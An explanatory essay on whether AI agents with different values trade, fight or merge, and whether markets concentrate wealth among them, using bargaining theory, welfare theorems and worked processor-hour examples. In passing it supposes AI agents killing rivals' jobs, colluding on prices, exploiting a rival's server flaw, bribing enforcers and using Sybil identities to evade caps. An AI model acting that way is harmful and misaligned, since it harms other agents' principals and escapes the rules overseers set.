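# Do AI agents with different values end up trading in markets, and does that make some of them rich?

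## What counts as a market, and what counts as inequality, among artificial agents?

Multiagent resource allocation is the study of how agents divide things that more than one of them could use. Chevaleyre, Dunne and colleagues write in *Issues in Multiagent Resource Allocation* that computer scientists in this field mostly ask how to find a division, while economists ask what makes a division good. Software agents have begun to negotiate and buy on people's behalf, so an old question now applies to them. If many agents want different things and nobody is in charge, will they trade with one another, and will trade make a few of them rich?

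Suppose a computing cluster has twenty processor-hours free tonight and five agents can use them. One models proteins, one forecasts the weather, one tests software, one translates an archive and one renders a film. No agent values the others' work. By morning they have used 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 processor-hours.

Researchers have proposed markets for this kind of case. *Incentive Engineering*, an early paper on computing markets, suggests auctioning each slice of processor time to the highest-bidding process, so that an urgent task can bid more. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, picture personal assistants bidding for computing power, datasets and priority slots for their users. In experiments reported in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Zhang and Chen (2026) have language-model agents (large language models with a goal, acting over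 many steps) compete for a fixed amount of one divisible resource under the Kelly mechanism, which gives each agent a share in proportion to its bid. The agents see past totals for the whole market, but they do not know how many rivals they have or what those rivals want.

An agent is a system that chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve some goal. Its values, which economists call preferences or a utility function, are its ranking of outcomes, written as numbers where a formula needs them. Agents have divergent values when their rankings differ, even if they aren't hostile to each other. For example, two trading programs that each maximise their own profit have divergent values because each prefers the outcome in which it holds the money. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, propose independence as the test of whether an agent has its own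 objective. An independent agent can pursue its objective even when that conflicts with the other agents or with the system. A planner, an executor and a reviewer that write code together fail this test because all three exist to serve one goal.

An agent's endowment is what it holds before any trade, and an allocation is who ends up holding what. An allocation is Pareto efficient when no change would make one agent better off without making another worse off. In a bargaining task from *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 of good B. Agent 1 values A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and Agent 2 has the opposite values. If they split both goods equally, each gets a value of 150. If Agent 1 takes all of A and Agent 2 all of B, each gets 200, so the equal split is not Pareto efficient. A Pareto efficient allocation can still leave one agent with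 nothing. If Agent 1 gets everything, it has a value of 300 and Agent 2 has zero, but the allocation is efficient because moving any unit to Agent 2 would make Agent 1 worse off.

### Dividing things without a planner

The five agents on the cluster could settle who gets the hours in several ways:

- Exchange: the film agent gives up hours tonight for a larger block tomorrow, or pays for the hours it takes.
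- Force: one agent kills the others' jobs, or floods the queue so that they cannot run.
- Command: one agent assigns the hours and the others comply.
- Merger: two agents give way to a single successor whose goal is a weighted mix of theirs.
- Sharing: all five draw on the pool in turn or in equal parts, and nobody pays anybody.

Only voluntary exchange is market-like, whether agents bargain over the terms or trade at prices that are the same for everyone. The outcome of bargaining depends heavily on each side's outside option, which is what it gets if the talks fail. When prices are common to all, the standard benchmark is competitive equilibrium, a set of prices at which every agent buys what it most wants within its budget and supply equals demand.

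Auctions are a borderline case. Chevaleyre and colleagues class them as centralised because the auctioneer decides the final allocation, whereas in a distributed procedure the allocation results from a series of local negotiations. But bidders can stay out and the goods are sold at a price, so it makes sense to count auctions as markets, though someone designed their rules.

It is harder to say whether deals made under threat count as market exchange. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from a research group that studies the long-term future, gives the case of Alice, who threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob, who cares about them, hands over resources. Bob may agree, but whether or not he does, he will probably see the world as worse than if Alice had never been there. That comparison is a better test of voluntary exchange than agreement alone, since agents also agree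 to things under threat.

### Private goods and shared facts

An agent that wants apples and one that wants bananas can each get what they want without making the other worse off, but if one wants a forest to stand and another wants it felled, both have to live with the same outcome. *Markets for Public Decision-making* (2018) makes the same distinction in terms of utility. With private goods, an agent's utility depends only on the bundle it receives, while a public decision is a single choice that affects everyone.

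Trade handles the fruit more easily because a swap of private goods changes only the holdings of the two agents that agreed to it. A deal over the forest affects every agent that cares about the forest, including those that took no part in the deal. Economists call such effects on outsiders externalities. Computing time is mostly, but not entirely, a private good. For example, Chevaleyre and colleagues point out that a network connection loses value when too many users share it.

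A single yes-or-no decision leaves no room for compromise, but several shared decisions can be traded against one another. In *Fair Public Decision Making*, Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016) describe a couple choosing a restaurant. Alice likes Italian food and dislikes Indian, and Bob has the opposite tastes, so one of them will be disappointed. If they are also going to see a film, Bob may accept Italian food in return for choosing the film. The paper also shows that allocating private goods is a special case of public decision making, in which each item is a decision about who owns it and every alternative benefits exactly one agent.

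Sometimes the parties can split the shared fact. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who would remove most of them to end the suffering of wild animals. Total victory is worth 100 to either side and defeat is worth 0, so an evenly matched fight is worth 50 to each. If the welfarists instead removed 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as most insects, Tomasik guesses that the result might be worth about 60 to each side. The numbers are invented, and the bargain works only because an ecosystem has parts that the two sides value differently. The bargain also requires that someone has the right to decide what happens to the ecosystem. For example, buying a plot in the Amazon saves its trees only if the owner controls whether they are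 cut down.

The apparent similarity of two agents' values is a poor guide to how well they can trade. Forethought describes Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but follow different deities, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. No act of worship serves both deities, so Annie and Bob each probably have more to gain from a deal with Claudia than from one with each other. By contrast, an agent that cares only about bliss and one that cares mainly about wisdom could put the same resources into a society whose members have both.

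### Measuring inequality

The usual summary of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when all shares are equal, to nearly 1, when one holder in a large group has everything. The version in *Fair Division Minimizing Inequality* compares every agent with every other. For n agents with holdings x₁ to xₙ,

G = (Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|) / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ).

The five agents have 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 hours. The gaps between the one-hour agent and the others are 1, 2, 3 and 9, which add up to 15. The two-hour agent's gaps to those above it are 1, 2 and 8, the three-hour agent's are 1 and 7, and the gap between the last two agents is 6. The total is 40. The formula counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 80. The denominator is 2 × 5 × 20 = 200, so the Gini coefficient is 80/200 = 0.4.

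The top holder has ten hours of the twenty, a share of 50%. The two measures can come apart, as other divisions among five agents show:

| Holdings | Gini coefficient | Top holder's share |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 20% |
| 5, 5, 5, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 20 | 0.8 | 100% |

A Gini coefficient of 0.4 can mean that one agent holds half of everything, or that three agents hold equal shares and two hold nothing. The top share is a more direct measure of whether a single agent dominates, and the bottom shares show whether any agents are left with nothing. The maximum Gini coefficient for n agents is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.8 for five agents and 0.999 for a thousand.

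The formulas also differ. Endriss (2013), in *Reduction of Economic Inequality in Combinatorial Domains*, uses the Lorenz curve, the running total from the poorest agent upward. For the five agents, that total goes 1, 3, 6, 10, 20, against 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 under equal shares. The shortfalls add up to 20 and the equal-share totals add up to 60, so the index is 20/60, or one third, instead of 0.4. With only a few agents, the choice of formula can account for a difference between two studies.

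### Wealth, satisfaction and power

Processor-hours can stand for wealth in this example because there is only one good. With apples and bananas, each fruit needs a price before an agent's holdings can be added up, and a change in prices alters every agent's wealth even if no fruit changes hands.

Satisfaction is how highly an agent ranks the outcome by its own values, and richer agents aren't necessarily more satisfied. If the protein agent needed one hour and finished its work, while the film agent needed forty hours and got ten, the film agent could be the least satisfied of the five even though it is the richest.

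We can say only "possibly" because utilities have no common unit. In the two-good bargain, each agent ended with 200, so the Gini coefficient of their utilities is 0. If we multiply all of Agent 1's numbers by 100, it still ranks every outcome the same way and makes the same choices. But the utilities are now 20,000 and 200, and the Gini coefficient is 0.49, just under the maximum of 0.5 for two agents, even though neither agent's situation has changed. Endriss and *Fair Division Minimizing Inequality* both apply the Gini coefficient to utilities, so their results are meaningful only if those utilities already share a scale. Even then, agents can't transfer satisfaction the way they can transfer money. Endriss points out that if an allocation of indivisible goods gives three agents utilities of 3, 32 and 4, there may be no allocation that gives each of them 13.

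One remedy is to put every agent on the same scale, as Tomasik does by scoring total victory at 100 for both sides. But counting each side's total victory equally is a moral choice, not a measurement. Pareto efficiency and envy-freeness avoid comparisons between agents' scales because they need only each agent's own ranking. An allocation is envy-free if no agent would prefer another's bundle to its own. This test is of little use for facts that all the agents share, since Alice would still be eating the same food if she swapped places with Bob at the restaurant.

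Power is the ability to change what other agents get. An agent that controls the cluster's job queue may hold no compute hours and still decide whose jobs run, so a Gini coefficient computed from hours would not measure that power.

Many agents act for a person or firm, called the agent's principal, and inequality among agents can differ from inequality among principals. Suppose ten agents get two hours each. The Gini coefficient among agents is 0. But if one user runs six of them and four other users run one each, the users hold 12, 2, 2, 2 and 2 hours, and the Gini coefficient among users is 0.4. The reverse can also happen, since very unequal agents may all work for the same firm. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, trace the gaps between users to whether people have agents at all, how good the agents are and how many each person can run. *The Agentic Web Requires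 New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that badly equipped agents lose in negotiation, a loss that can fall on the people they represent. It also argues that agents could reduce the power that online platforms now have over users.

### Three claims that can come apart

The worry about rich agents combines three claims: that agents with different values will trade, that trade concentrates wealth, and that good design can prevent the concentration. Each can be true while the others are false, though people often argue for them together.

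Agents may trade without concentrating wealth. In the two-good bargain, both agents go from 150 to 200 by swapping, and neither gets ahead of the other. Trade might also concentrate wealth wherever it occurs but do no harm in practice, because the agents fight or merge instead of trading. An unequal division doesn't prove that trade caused it, since the agent with ten hours may have started with them or taken them. To show that trade was the cause, one has to compare the final holdings with the endowments, and ideally also with what the same agents would have held without trading.

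A design can work whether or not the other claims hold. Lee and colleagues mention allocation caps as one remedy when the agents of well-resourced users monopolise scarce slots. If each agent in the cluster is capped at five hours, the most unequal way to use all twenty hours is 5, 5, 5, 5 and 0, which has a Gini coefficient of 0.2. That limit holds whether the agents trade, fight or take orders, and even if trade would never have concentrated anything. But because the cap applies to each agent, a user who enters four agents under different names, known as Sybil identities, can still collect all twenty hours.

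## Why would agents that want different things trade with one another?

Two agents have a reason to trade when each holds something that the other values more. They don't have to like each other or share a goal, and wanting different things usually makes a deal easier to find. In economic theory, under certain conditions, self-interested agents will keep trading until no mutual gain remains, and competition will push their terms towards market prices. Several of those conditions are doubtful for artificial agents.

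### A worked exchange

Agent 1 and Agent 2 each hold 10 units of good x and 10 units of good y. Agent 1 cares more about x and has the utility x^0.75 y^0.25. Agent 2 cares more about y and has the utility x^0.25 y^0.75. Both start with a utility of 10. With these utilities, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, doubling both goods doubles the utility, so a 14% gain in utility is worth as much to either agent as 14% more of both goods.

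At the start, Agent 1 would give up to 3 units of y for each extra unit of x, and Agent 2 would accept as little as a third of a unit of y for each unit of x. A small trade at any rate between those two leaves both better off. At one for one, each agent's holdings are worth 20. An agent with this kind of utility spends three quarters of its budget on its favourite good, so Agent 1 wants 15 units of x and 5 of y, while Agent 2 wants 5 of x and 15 of y. Together they want exactly the 20 units of each good that exist, so one for one is the competitive price.

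Each agent's utility rises from 10 to 15^0.75 × 5^0.25, or about 11.4, although nobody has produced anything. The gain comes entirely from the difference in what they want. If both agents had Agent 1's values, no swap could have helped them both.

Now Agent 1 starts with 16 units of each good and Agent 2 starts with 4 of each. If p is the price of x in units of y, Agent 1 has a budget of 16p + 16 and spends three quarters of it on x, which buys 12(p + 1)/p units. Agent 2 has a budget of 4p + 4 and spends a quarter of it on x, which buys (p + 1)/p units. Total demand for x, 13(p + 1)/p, must equal the supply of 20, so p = 13/7, or about 1.86.

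| | Agent 1 (rich) | Agent 2 (poor) |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment (x, y) | 16, 16 | 4, 4 |
| After trade (x, y) | 18.5, 11.4 | 1.5, 8.6 |
| Utility | 16 → 16.4 | 4 → 5.6 |
| Gain | about 2% | about 40% |
| Share of wealth at market prices | 80% | 20% |

Agent 2, the poor agent, gains far more in proportion because Agent 1's large budget drives up the price of x, which Agent 2 wants to sell. Agent 1 still has four fifths of the wealth after the trade. At a common price, every purchase exchanges things of equal value, so no agent can leave the market with a bundle worth more than the one it brought. At these prices, the Gini coefficient of wealth is 0.3 both before and after the trade.

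The agents gained from trading because they had different values, and each agent's share depended on what it owned at the start. Values would also affect the shares if the agents started with different goods, because an agent that owned only x would be richer when others wanted x.

### Why market outcomes are efficient

The first welfare theorem generalises the example by showing that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. If another division of the same goods made one agent better off and nobody worse off, the better-off agent's new bundle would have to cost more than its budget, or it would have bought that bundle already. Everyone else's new bundle would have to cost at least as much as their old one, or they could have bought something slightly better with the money left over. The new division would therefore cost more than all the endowments are worth, which is impossible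 because it contains the same goods at the same prices.

The proof assumes that agents always want a little more of something, take prices as fixed and care only about what they themselves hold. It fails if an agent is large enough to move prices, or if it minds when someone else cuts down a forest.

The theorem holds even if one agent owns everything, which is an equilibrium because the others have nothing to offer. Arrow and Debreu also describe the converse result, that a competitive equilibrium can realise any Pareto-optimal allocation, given the right endowments and some further technical conditions. Anyone who wants a more even result from the same market therefore has to change what the agents start with, for example by giving them equal budgets.

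### How bargaining approaches market prices

The calculation above finds a price but doesn't show who would set it. The nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras imagined an auctioneer setting it. *The Edgeworth Conjecture*, a chapter of a microeconomics textbook, contrasts this with Francis Edgeworth's 1881 approach, which starts with two people haggling. They will stop at a division that is Pareto efficient and leaves neither worse off than before they traded. Many divisions meet both conditions, and which one they reach depends on their bargaining power and skill, including the patience to wait for a better offer.

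In the unequal example, if Agent 1 concedes nothing, it can reach a utility of about 17.5 and leave Agent 2 at 4. If Agent 2 is the better bargainer, it can reach about 6.1 and leave Agent 1 at 16. Trading at the market price leaves Agent 1 at 16.4 and Agent 2 at 5.6, so Agent 2, the poorer agent, has good reason to prefer a market to a private negotiation with a tougher bargainer.

Agents with the same values can still have reason to trade if their holdings differ. In the textbook's example, two agents both have the utility √(xy), but one has 2.5 units of x and 0.5 of y, and the other has the reverse. Every efficient deal leaves each agent with as much x as y. The x-holder can end up with anything from 1.12 to 1.88 units of each, and competition from rival traders narrows that range.

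Suppose there are two x-holders and two y-holders, and that the y-holders have driven the hardest possible bargain. Each x-holder gets 1.12 of each good and each y-holder gets 1.88. Both x-holders can now leave with one of the y-holders, pooling 5.5 units of x and 3.5 of y. That pool is worth a combined utility of √(5.5 × 3.5), or about 4.39, while the old deal gave the three of them 4.12. All three can gain, so the hard bargain falls apart. The same reasoning protects y-holders against a hard bargain by x-holders. As the number of agents grows, the deals that survive every such defection close in on the competitive outcome of 1.5:

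| Agents of each type | Units of each good an x-holder can end up with |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 to 1.88 |
| 2 | 1.39 to 1.61 |
| 3 | 1.43 to 1.57 |
| 10 | 1.48 to 1.52 |

The surviving deals form what economists call the core. An allocation is in the core if no group could make all its members better off by trading only among themselves. Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved the general result in 1963. Weller (1979) summarises it as saying that if an economy has a fixed number of types of trader and grows by adding equal numbers of each, the set of core allocations converges to the set of competitive allocations.

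Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, thought the fixed types unrealistic, because the theorem needs many traders of each type and real traders differ in their holdings and tastes. The paper instead treats traders as points on a line, each too small to matter alone. In that model the core and the competitive allocations coincide exactly. Fixed types are easier to accept for software agents, since a developer can run thousands of copies of one agent. But copies that take orders from one owner may bargain as a bloc, and so act as a single large trader. Aumann warns that the result doesn't apply to markets where some traders are individually significant, and gives General Motors as an example.

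Agents with separate owners might also act together. Cowen (2026), in *The economics of agents*, expects suppliers to try to use agents to collude, possibly in ways that they did not intend and that the law can't easily detect. Cowen adds that collusion tends to be unstable, so prices may rise for a while and then drop suddenly. The number of agents in a market is therefore a poor measure of how competitive it is.

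### Which kinds of cooperation a market can represent

Agents cooperate in many ways that don't look like buying and selling, such as forming teams, sharing data and splitting the proceeds. Shapley and Shubik (1968), in *On Market Games*, worked out which of these situations have the same structure as a market. They describe a situation by listing the total that each possible group of agents can secure on its own. They call this list a market game if an exchange economy with money could generate it.

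They proved that a game is a market game exactly when it is totally balanced. In a totally balanced game, every group of agents, including the whole population, has a core, meaning that the group can divide its joint earnings so that no subset would do better by leaving.

No division is stable when three agents can get only 1 together and any two of them can also get 1 without the third. Each pair must receive at least 1 to stay in the group. Each agent belongs to two pairs, so the three pairs' shares add up to twice the total. The total would therefore have to be at least 1.5, but the agents have only 1, so some pair can always do better by dropping the third agent. Majority voting over a fixed prize has this structure, so no market can represent it.

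Shapley and Shubik prove that every totally balanced game is a market game by constructing the market. Each agent brings one unit of a personal commodity, in effect its own time, and divides it among the groups it could work with. A group that gets half of each member's time earns half of what it could earn with all of their time. The construction suits software agents reasonably well, since they can split their running time between projects.

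This result shows only that a market could produce the same list of group earnings, not that agents facing such a list will open one. The paper also assumes an ideal money that can be transferred without cost, perfectly divisible goods, and traders who care only about their own final holdings. Knowing that a game can be represented as a market also doesn't determine who gets what. *Competitive Outcomes in the Cores of Market Games* (Shapley and Shubik, 1975) showed that for any division in the core of a market game, some market representing that game has that division as its only competitive outcome.

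### Paying the neighbour to stop

The first welfare theorem can fail when agents' actions have side effects on others, but agents may be able to bargain over those side effects. According to the Coase theorem, if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the right at the start.

Suppose the film agent's uploads slow the network it shares with the weather agent on the computing cluster. Uploading at full speed is worth 60 to the film agent and costs the weather agent 100. If the weather agent has a right to a clear network, the film agent can't offer enough to buy it. If the film agent has a right to upload, the weather agent can pay it 80 to stop, which leaves each of them 20 better off than if the uploads continued. The uploads stop in either case, but the weather agent is 80 poorer when the film agent starts with the right.

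In practice, people rarely strike such deals, because they would have to find everyone affected, agree on terms and enforce them. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, argues that AI agents could remove most of that work. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Everyone would have a personal agent that knows their preferences and constantly negotiates for them. Residents' agents would charge a delivery truck a high price to enter a street where a child has asthma, and the truck's agent would either pay or choose another route. They would charge nothing to a neighbour in labour who needs to get to hospital. Ten thousand people near a factory could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for accepting more pollution.

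Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, also writes that AI is "collapsing" these costs. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2026), in *The Coasean singularity*, expect AI agents to reduce transaction costs dramatically, but say the results depend on how capable the agents are and whether they work within one platform or across several. Lower costs can also do harm. One reader replied to Krier that some frictions carry information. In the reader's example, AI makes it trivial to send tailored job applications, so an application no longer shows that the sender really wants the job.

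Krier accepts that somebody must decide who holds which rights, and calls this "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". The choice can change the outcome the parties reach, contrary to the simple theorem. A poor farmer who needs cash now may sell pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory, when a richer farmer with the same land would have refused. Willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as need, so when the parties start with unequal resources, bargaining tends to favour whoever already has more.

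Another difficulty is that if a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street, each can hold out for most of the profit. Krier suggests a club whose members privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software then makes the developer a single offer. Every member receives the same payment, so Krier argues that they gain nothing by inflating their numbers.

That depends on how the software sets the payment. Suppose three owners would accept 10, 20 and 30, and the developer can afford 120 in total. If all three must receive the same amount, and at least their own minimum, they get 30 each when they report honestly. But if the most reluctant owner claims 40, the payment rises to 40 each, which the developer can still afford. Krier also proposes taxing people on the prices they claim, which would discourage exaggeration. An authority would have to make the owners pay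 this tax, so the arrangement would no longer be purely voluntary.

### Property and enforcement

All these results assume that an agent can refuse a deal and keep what it has, as an unhappy trader can in Edgeworth's account. If a stronger agent can seize a weaker one's endowment, the weaker agent that refuses a deal keeps only what the stronger one chooses to leave it. The stronger agent may then prefer force to trade.

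Contracts matter when the two halves of a trade happen at different times. The agents in the worked example can swap x for y on the spot. But if the film agent gives up processor-hours tonight in return for more tomorrow, it needs some assurance that it will get them. Krier suggests escrow accounts and reputation systems for small deals, backed by courts, and says the scheme needs a state to enforce contracts and prevent violence.

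Even with a state, someone has to enforce the state's own promises. Krier discusses this problem under the name "political Coase theorem", a term from the economist Daron Acemoglu. A ruler might gain from promising not to expropriate anyone, but nobody can hold the ruler to the promise later. Krier's remedies are public records of agreements and automated auditing of officials, which discourage breaking promises but don't make it impossible. The Cosmos Institute, which hosts Krier's essay, also published a reader's related worry that someone with a more powerful agent could cheat the payment system and bribe the enforcer.

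### When agents hide what they want

Even when negotiating takes little effort, a seller gains by exaggerating how much it values a good, and a buyer gains by understating how much it wants the good. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that this dishonesty can prevent trades that would benefit both sides, under any bargaining procedure.

In their model, a seller owns one indivisible object and a buyer may want it. Each knows its own valuation but only the range and probabilities of the other's. If the two ranges overlap and every value in them is possible, no procedure can meet all three of these conditions without money from outside: each side does best by reporting its valuation truthfully if the other does, neither expects to lose by taking part, and the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.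 The result also covers informal haggling, because for any equilibrium of a bargaining game, a broker could collect honest reports, work out what each side would have done in that game and impose the same outcome.

For example, suppose both valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Honesty is safe under a rule that, whenever the buyer's report is higher than the seller's, the buyer pays the seller's reported value and the seller receives the buyer's reported value. Neither side's report changes its own price. But the broker pays out more than it collects, and the shortfall equals the gain from the trade. The shortfall averages 1/6 when encounters without a trade are included, and Myerson and Satterthwaite found that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

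In this case, no procedure without a subsidy has a higher expected gain than a game in which the buyer and seller each name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two thirds of its valuation plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two thirds of its valuation plus 1/12. A seller who values the object at 0.4 asks for about 0.52, and a buyer who values it at 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, though both could have gained. A buyer and seller trade only if the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. This rules out seven in every sixteen worthwhile trades, but they are the least valuable ones, so about 16% of the possible gain is lost.

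So hidden values reduce trade between two agents without eliminating it, and how much they reduce it varies with the setting:

- If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, each with equal probability, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade, as Myerson and Satterthwaite themselves point out.
- McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, finds that private information costs at most half of the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.
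- Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that the value of an object to an agent is independent of how much money it has. Fully efficient trade then becomes possible if private information doesn't affect the agents' utilities too strongly.
- Numbers help here as they do with the core. Research surveyed in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

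The loss arises because each side gains by hiding how much it values the good, so faster negotiation would not remove it on its own. Trade is most likely to be efficient in large markets for standard goods such as processor-hours, and less likely to be when two agents negotiate over something only one can supply.

### When everyone shares the result

Agreeing on shared outcomes tends to get harder as more agents are involved. Suppose ten agents would each gain 10 from saving a forest, and saving it costs 60. If they split the cost, each pays 6 and ends up 4 better off. But if the other nine will pay anyway, the tenth does better by paying nothing and keeping the full 10. All ten are in the same position, so they may each wait for the others and lose the forest. Economists call this free riding. It doesn't arise with apples, because an agent that doesn't pay for an apple doesn't get one.

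Krier blames transaction costs for the failure to fund a local park, and contracts that are easy to make would solve part of the problem. The ten agents could sign an agreement that takes effect only if all of them join. An agent that refused would then lose the forest and the gain of 4 it would bring.

This works well if everyone knows that the forest is worth 10 to each agent. If values are private, an agent can say that the forest is worth only 1 to it and offer to pay 1. The other nine would still gain by covering the remaining 59, at about 6.6 each, so the lie succeeds. The lie can still work if four agents tell it. If five do, the other five would pay at most 10 each, so the total would be at most 55 of the 60 needed, and the forest would be lost. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Eric Maskin studied public goods of this kind and found, according to Myerson and Satterthwaite, that efficiency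 and voluntary participation may be incompatible for a very general class of problems.

Requiring unanimous consent also becomes less practical as the group grows, because one agent can block everyone else by refusing or asking for a special payment. Dropping the requirement brings back free riding. For some shared questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, Krier proposes that the agents negotiate with equal votes regardless of wealth, which takes those questions out of the market.

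## When would they fight, give orders or merge instead?

Agents that could gain from trade may fight over resources instead. They may also follow one agent's orders because that takes less effort than negotiating every task, or replace themselves with a single successor that serves them all.

### Why both sides usually lose by fighting

Suppose two agents dispute 100 processor-hours. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all the hours, and each loses the equivalent of 10 hours whether it wins or not. An agent that fights can therefore expect 50 − 10 = 40 hours, so both do better with any split that gives each more than 40, such as 50–50 or 58–42.

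Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls this set of deals the bargaining range. If A wins with probability p, and fighting costs A and B fractions c_A and c_B of the prize, the range for A's share runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. Such a range exists whenever fighting is costly, the prize is divisible and neither side likes gambling for its own sake. Fearon, writing about states, concluded that the lack of an authority to prevent war isn't enough to explain one. An explanation must also show why the two sides couldn't find a deal that both preferred to fighting.

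A deal that avoids a fight can still be very unequal. If A would win 80% of the time, the deal would give A 70 to 90 of the 100 hours. B would get at most 30, even if it had owned all 100 before A made its threat.

### What can remove the deal

**Private information.** If each agent believes it has a 65% chance of winning, each expects 55 hours from a fight, and no split of the 100 hours can give both that much. Fearon argues that rational agents with the same information would agree on the odds, so they could settle by sharing what they know. But each gains by appearing stronger or more willing to fight than it is.

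Suppose A knows the odds are even but doesn't know whether B would use up 10 hours or 40 in a fight. B will let A have up to 60 hours in the first case and up to 90 in the second. If the two cases are equally likely, A can demand 60 and be sure of getting it, or demand 90 and get 90 half the time and a fight worth 40 the other half, for an average of 65. A does better by demanding 90, so half the time they fight. B can't prevent this by saying it would use up only 10 hours, since it would say the same if the true number were 40.

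Proving strength can also reduce it. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Fearon points out that Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's army, and that Japan could have ruined its war plan by explaining it. An AI agent that could break into a rival's server through an unknown flaw would have the same difficulty. It could prove its strength by describing the flaw, but the rival could then fix the flaw.

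Even agents that know everything about each other can fail to reach a deal because of a **commitment problem**, where one of them would later gain by breaking it. Suppose whichever agent attacks first wins 65% of the time, and each can expect 55 hours from a surprise attack. Both would then need at least 55 hours to prefer a deal, which no split of the 100 hours can provide. In general, this happens when the advantage of attacking over defending is larger than the combined resources both sides would use up by fighting. The prospect of future dealings doesn't help if the loser of the first fight is gone for good.

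A change in relative strength can have the same effect. Suppose 100 hours become available on each of ten nights, and the winner of a fight gets all the hours from then on. B has an even chance of winning tonight, but an upgrade to A will cut that chance to 10% tomorrow. If B fights tonight, it can expect half of 1,000 hours minus the 10 it loses by fighting, or 490. If it waits, A can offer it no more than a fight tomorrow would be worth, which is 10% of 900 hours minus 10, or 80. Even if A gives up all 100 of tonight's hours, B gets only 180 by waiting, so it attacks.

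Both would have preferred 50 hours each every night, but A can't commit to keeping that split after the upgrade. As Fearon puts it, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later, not an attack. A might avoid the fight by limiting its upgrade or sharing the new hardware with B.

**Indivisible stakes.** Only one agent can hold the master key to the cluster's job queue. If the key is worth 100 to each of them and a fight is worth 40 to each, neither will give up the key for nothing. Fearon finds indivisibility a less convincing explanation for fighting than the other two, because the parties can usually pay compensation, take turns or draw lots. A coin toss for the key is worth 50 to each agent, which is more than the 40 from fighting.

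Powell (2006) also argues that a deal is possible even when the stakes can't be divided, and that the difficulty is another commitment problem. The agent that loses the toss gets nothing, and a fight is still worth 40 to it, so it will fight unless something makes it accept the result.

### Taking can be efficient too

When everyone knows who would win, the weaker side may give way without a fight. Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, model a society in which a known ranking of strength replaces property. A stronger agent can take anything from a weaker one at no cost. The society is in equilibrium when no agent wants anything that is unclaimed or held by a weaker agent.

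Suppose the film agent is the strongest on the cluster, followed by the weather agent and then the protein agent. Of the 20 hours, the film agent takes the 12 it can use, the weather agent takes the 6 it can use, and the protein agent gets the last 2, though it could use 5. The software-testing and translation agents get nothing.

The result is Pareto efficient. The film agent has all it can use, so taking any of its hours would make it worse off. If its share stays fixed, the same is true of the weather agent, and then of the protein agent. But the Gini coefficient is 0.6, and two agents have nothing.

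An efficient allocation doesn't show that a market produced it. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example in which a market and a jungle, where the strong take from the weak, assign houses the same way. A chief owns the houses and wants only gold, while merchants own gold and want one house each. In the market, the richest merchant gets its favourite house, the next richest gets its favourite of those left, and so on. If the merchants rank in the same order by strength as by wealth, each would take the same house by force in the jungle. To tell the two systems apart, an observer would need to know whether the weaker party could have refused.

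The strongest agent isn't always the richest, at least when wealth means the market value of what an agent holds. If it most wants the house that all the others rank last, it can be the poorest at some market prices.

The model makes assumptions that matter for artificial agents. Weaker agents can't join forces, and each agent can consume only so much. Without that limit, the strongest agent would take everything, as an agent that makes films might if it could always render at a higher resolution. Piccione adds that when goods have to be produced, a strong agent may choose a method that meets its own needs but leaves less for others than another method would. Unlike the market, the jungle rewards strength rather than production, though Rubinstein notes that strength can be useful to a society that has to defend itself.

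### Threats that come before a trade

Agents can also combine force and trade. In *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box*, Houba and Luttens (2025) study a stronger agent that can seize some bundles of goods but not others, and can trade afterwards.

In their example, the weaker agent starts with all 4 units of each of two goods. The stronger agent's utility is the amount it has of the first good times the amount it has of the second. The best bundle it can seize contains 2 units of the first good and about 2.7 of the second, for a utility of 5.3. But if it can dictate the terms of the later trade, it does better to seize 1 unit of the first good and all 4 of the second. That bundle gives it a utility of only 4, but leaves the weaker agent with 3 units of the first good and none of the second.

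The weaker agent will now accept a trade that leaves it with only 0.75 units of each good. The stronger agent ends up with 3.25 of each and a utility of about 10.6. If the weaker agent could dictate the terms instead, the stronger agent would seize the bundle it likes best and end up with about 2.3 of each.

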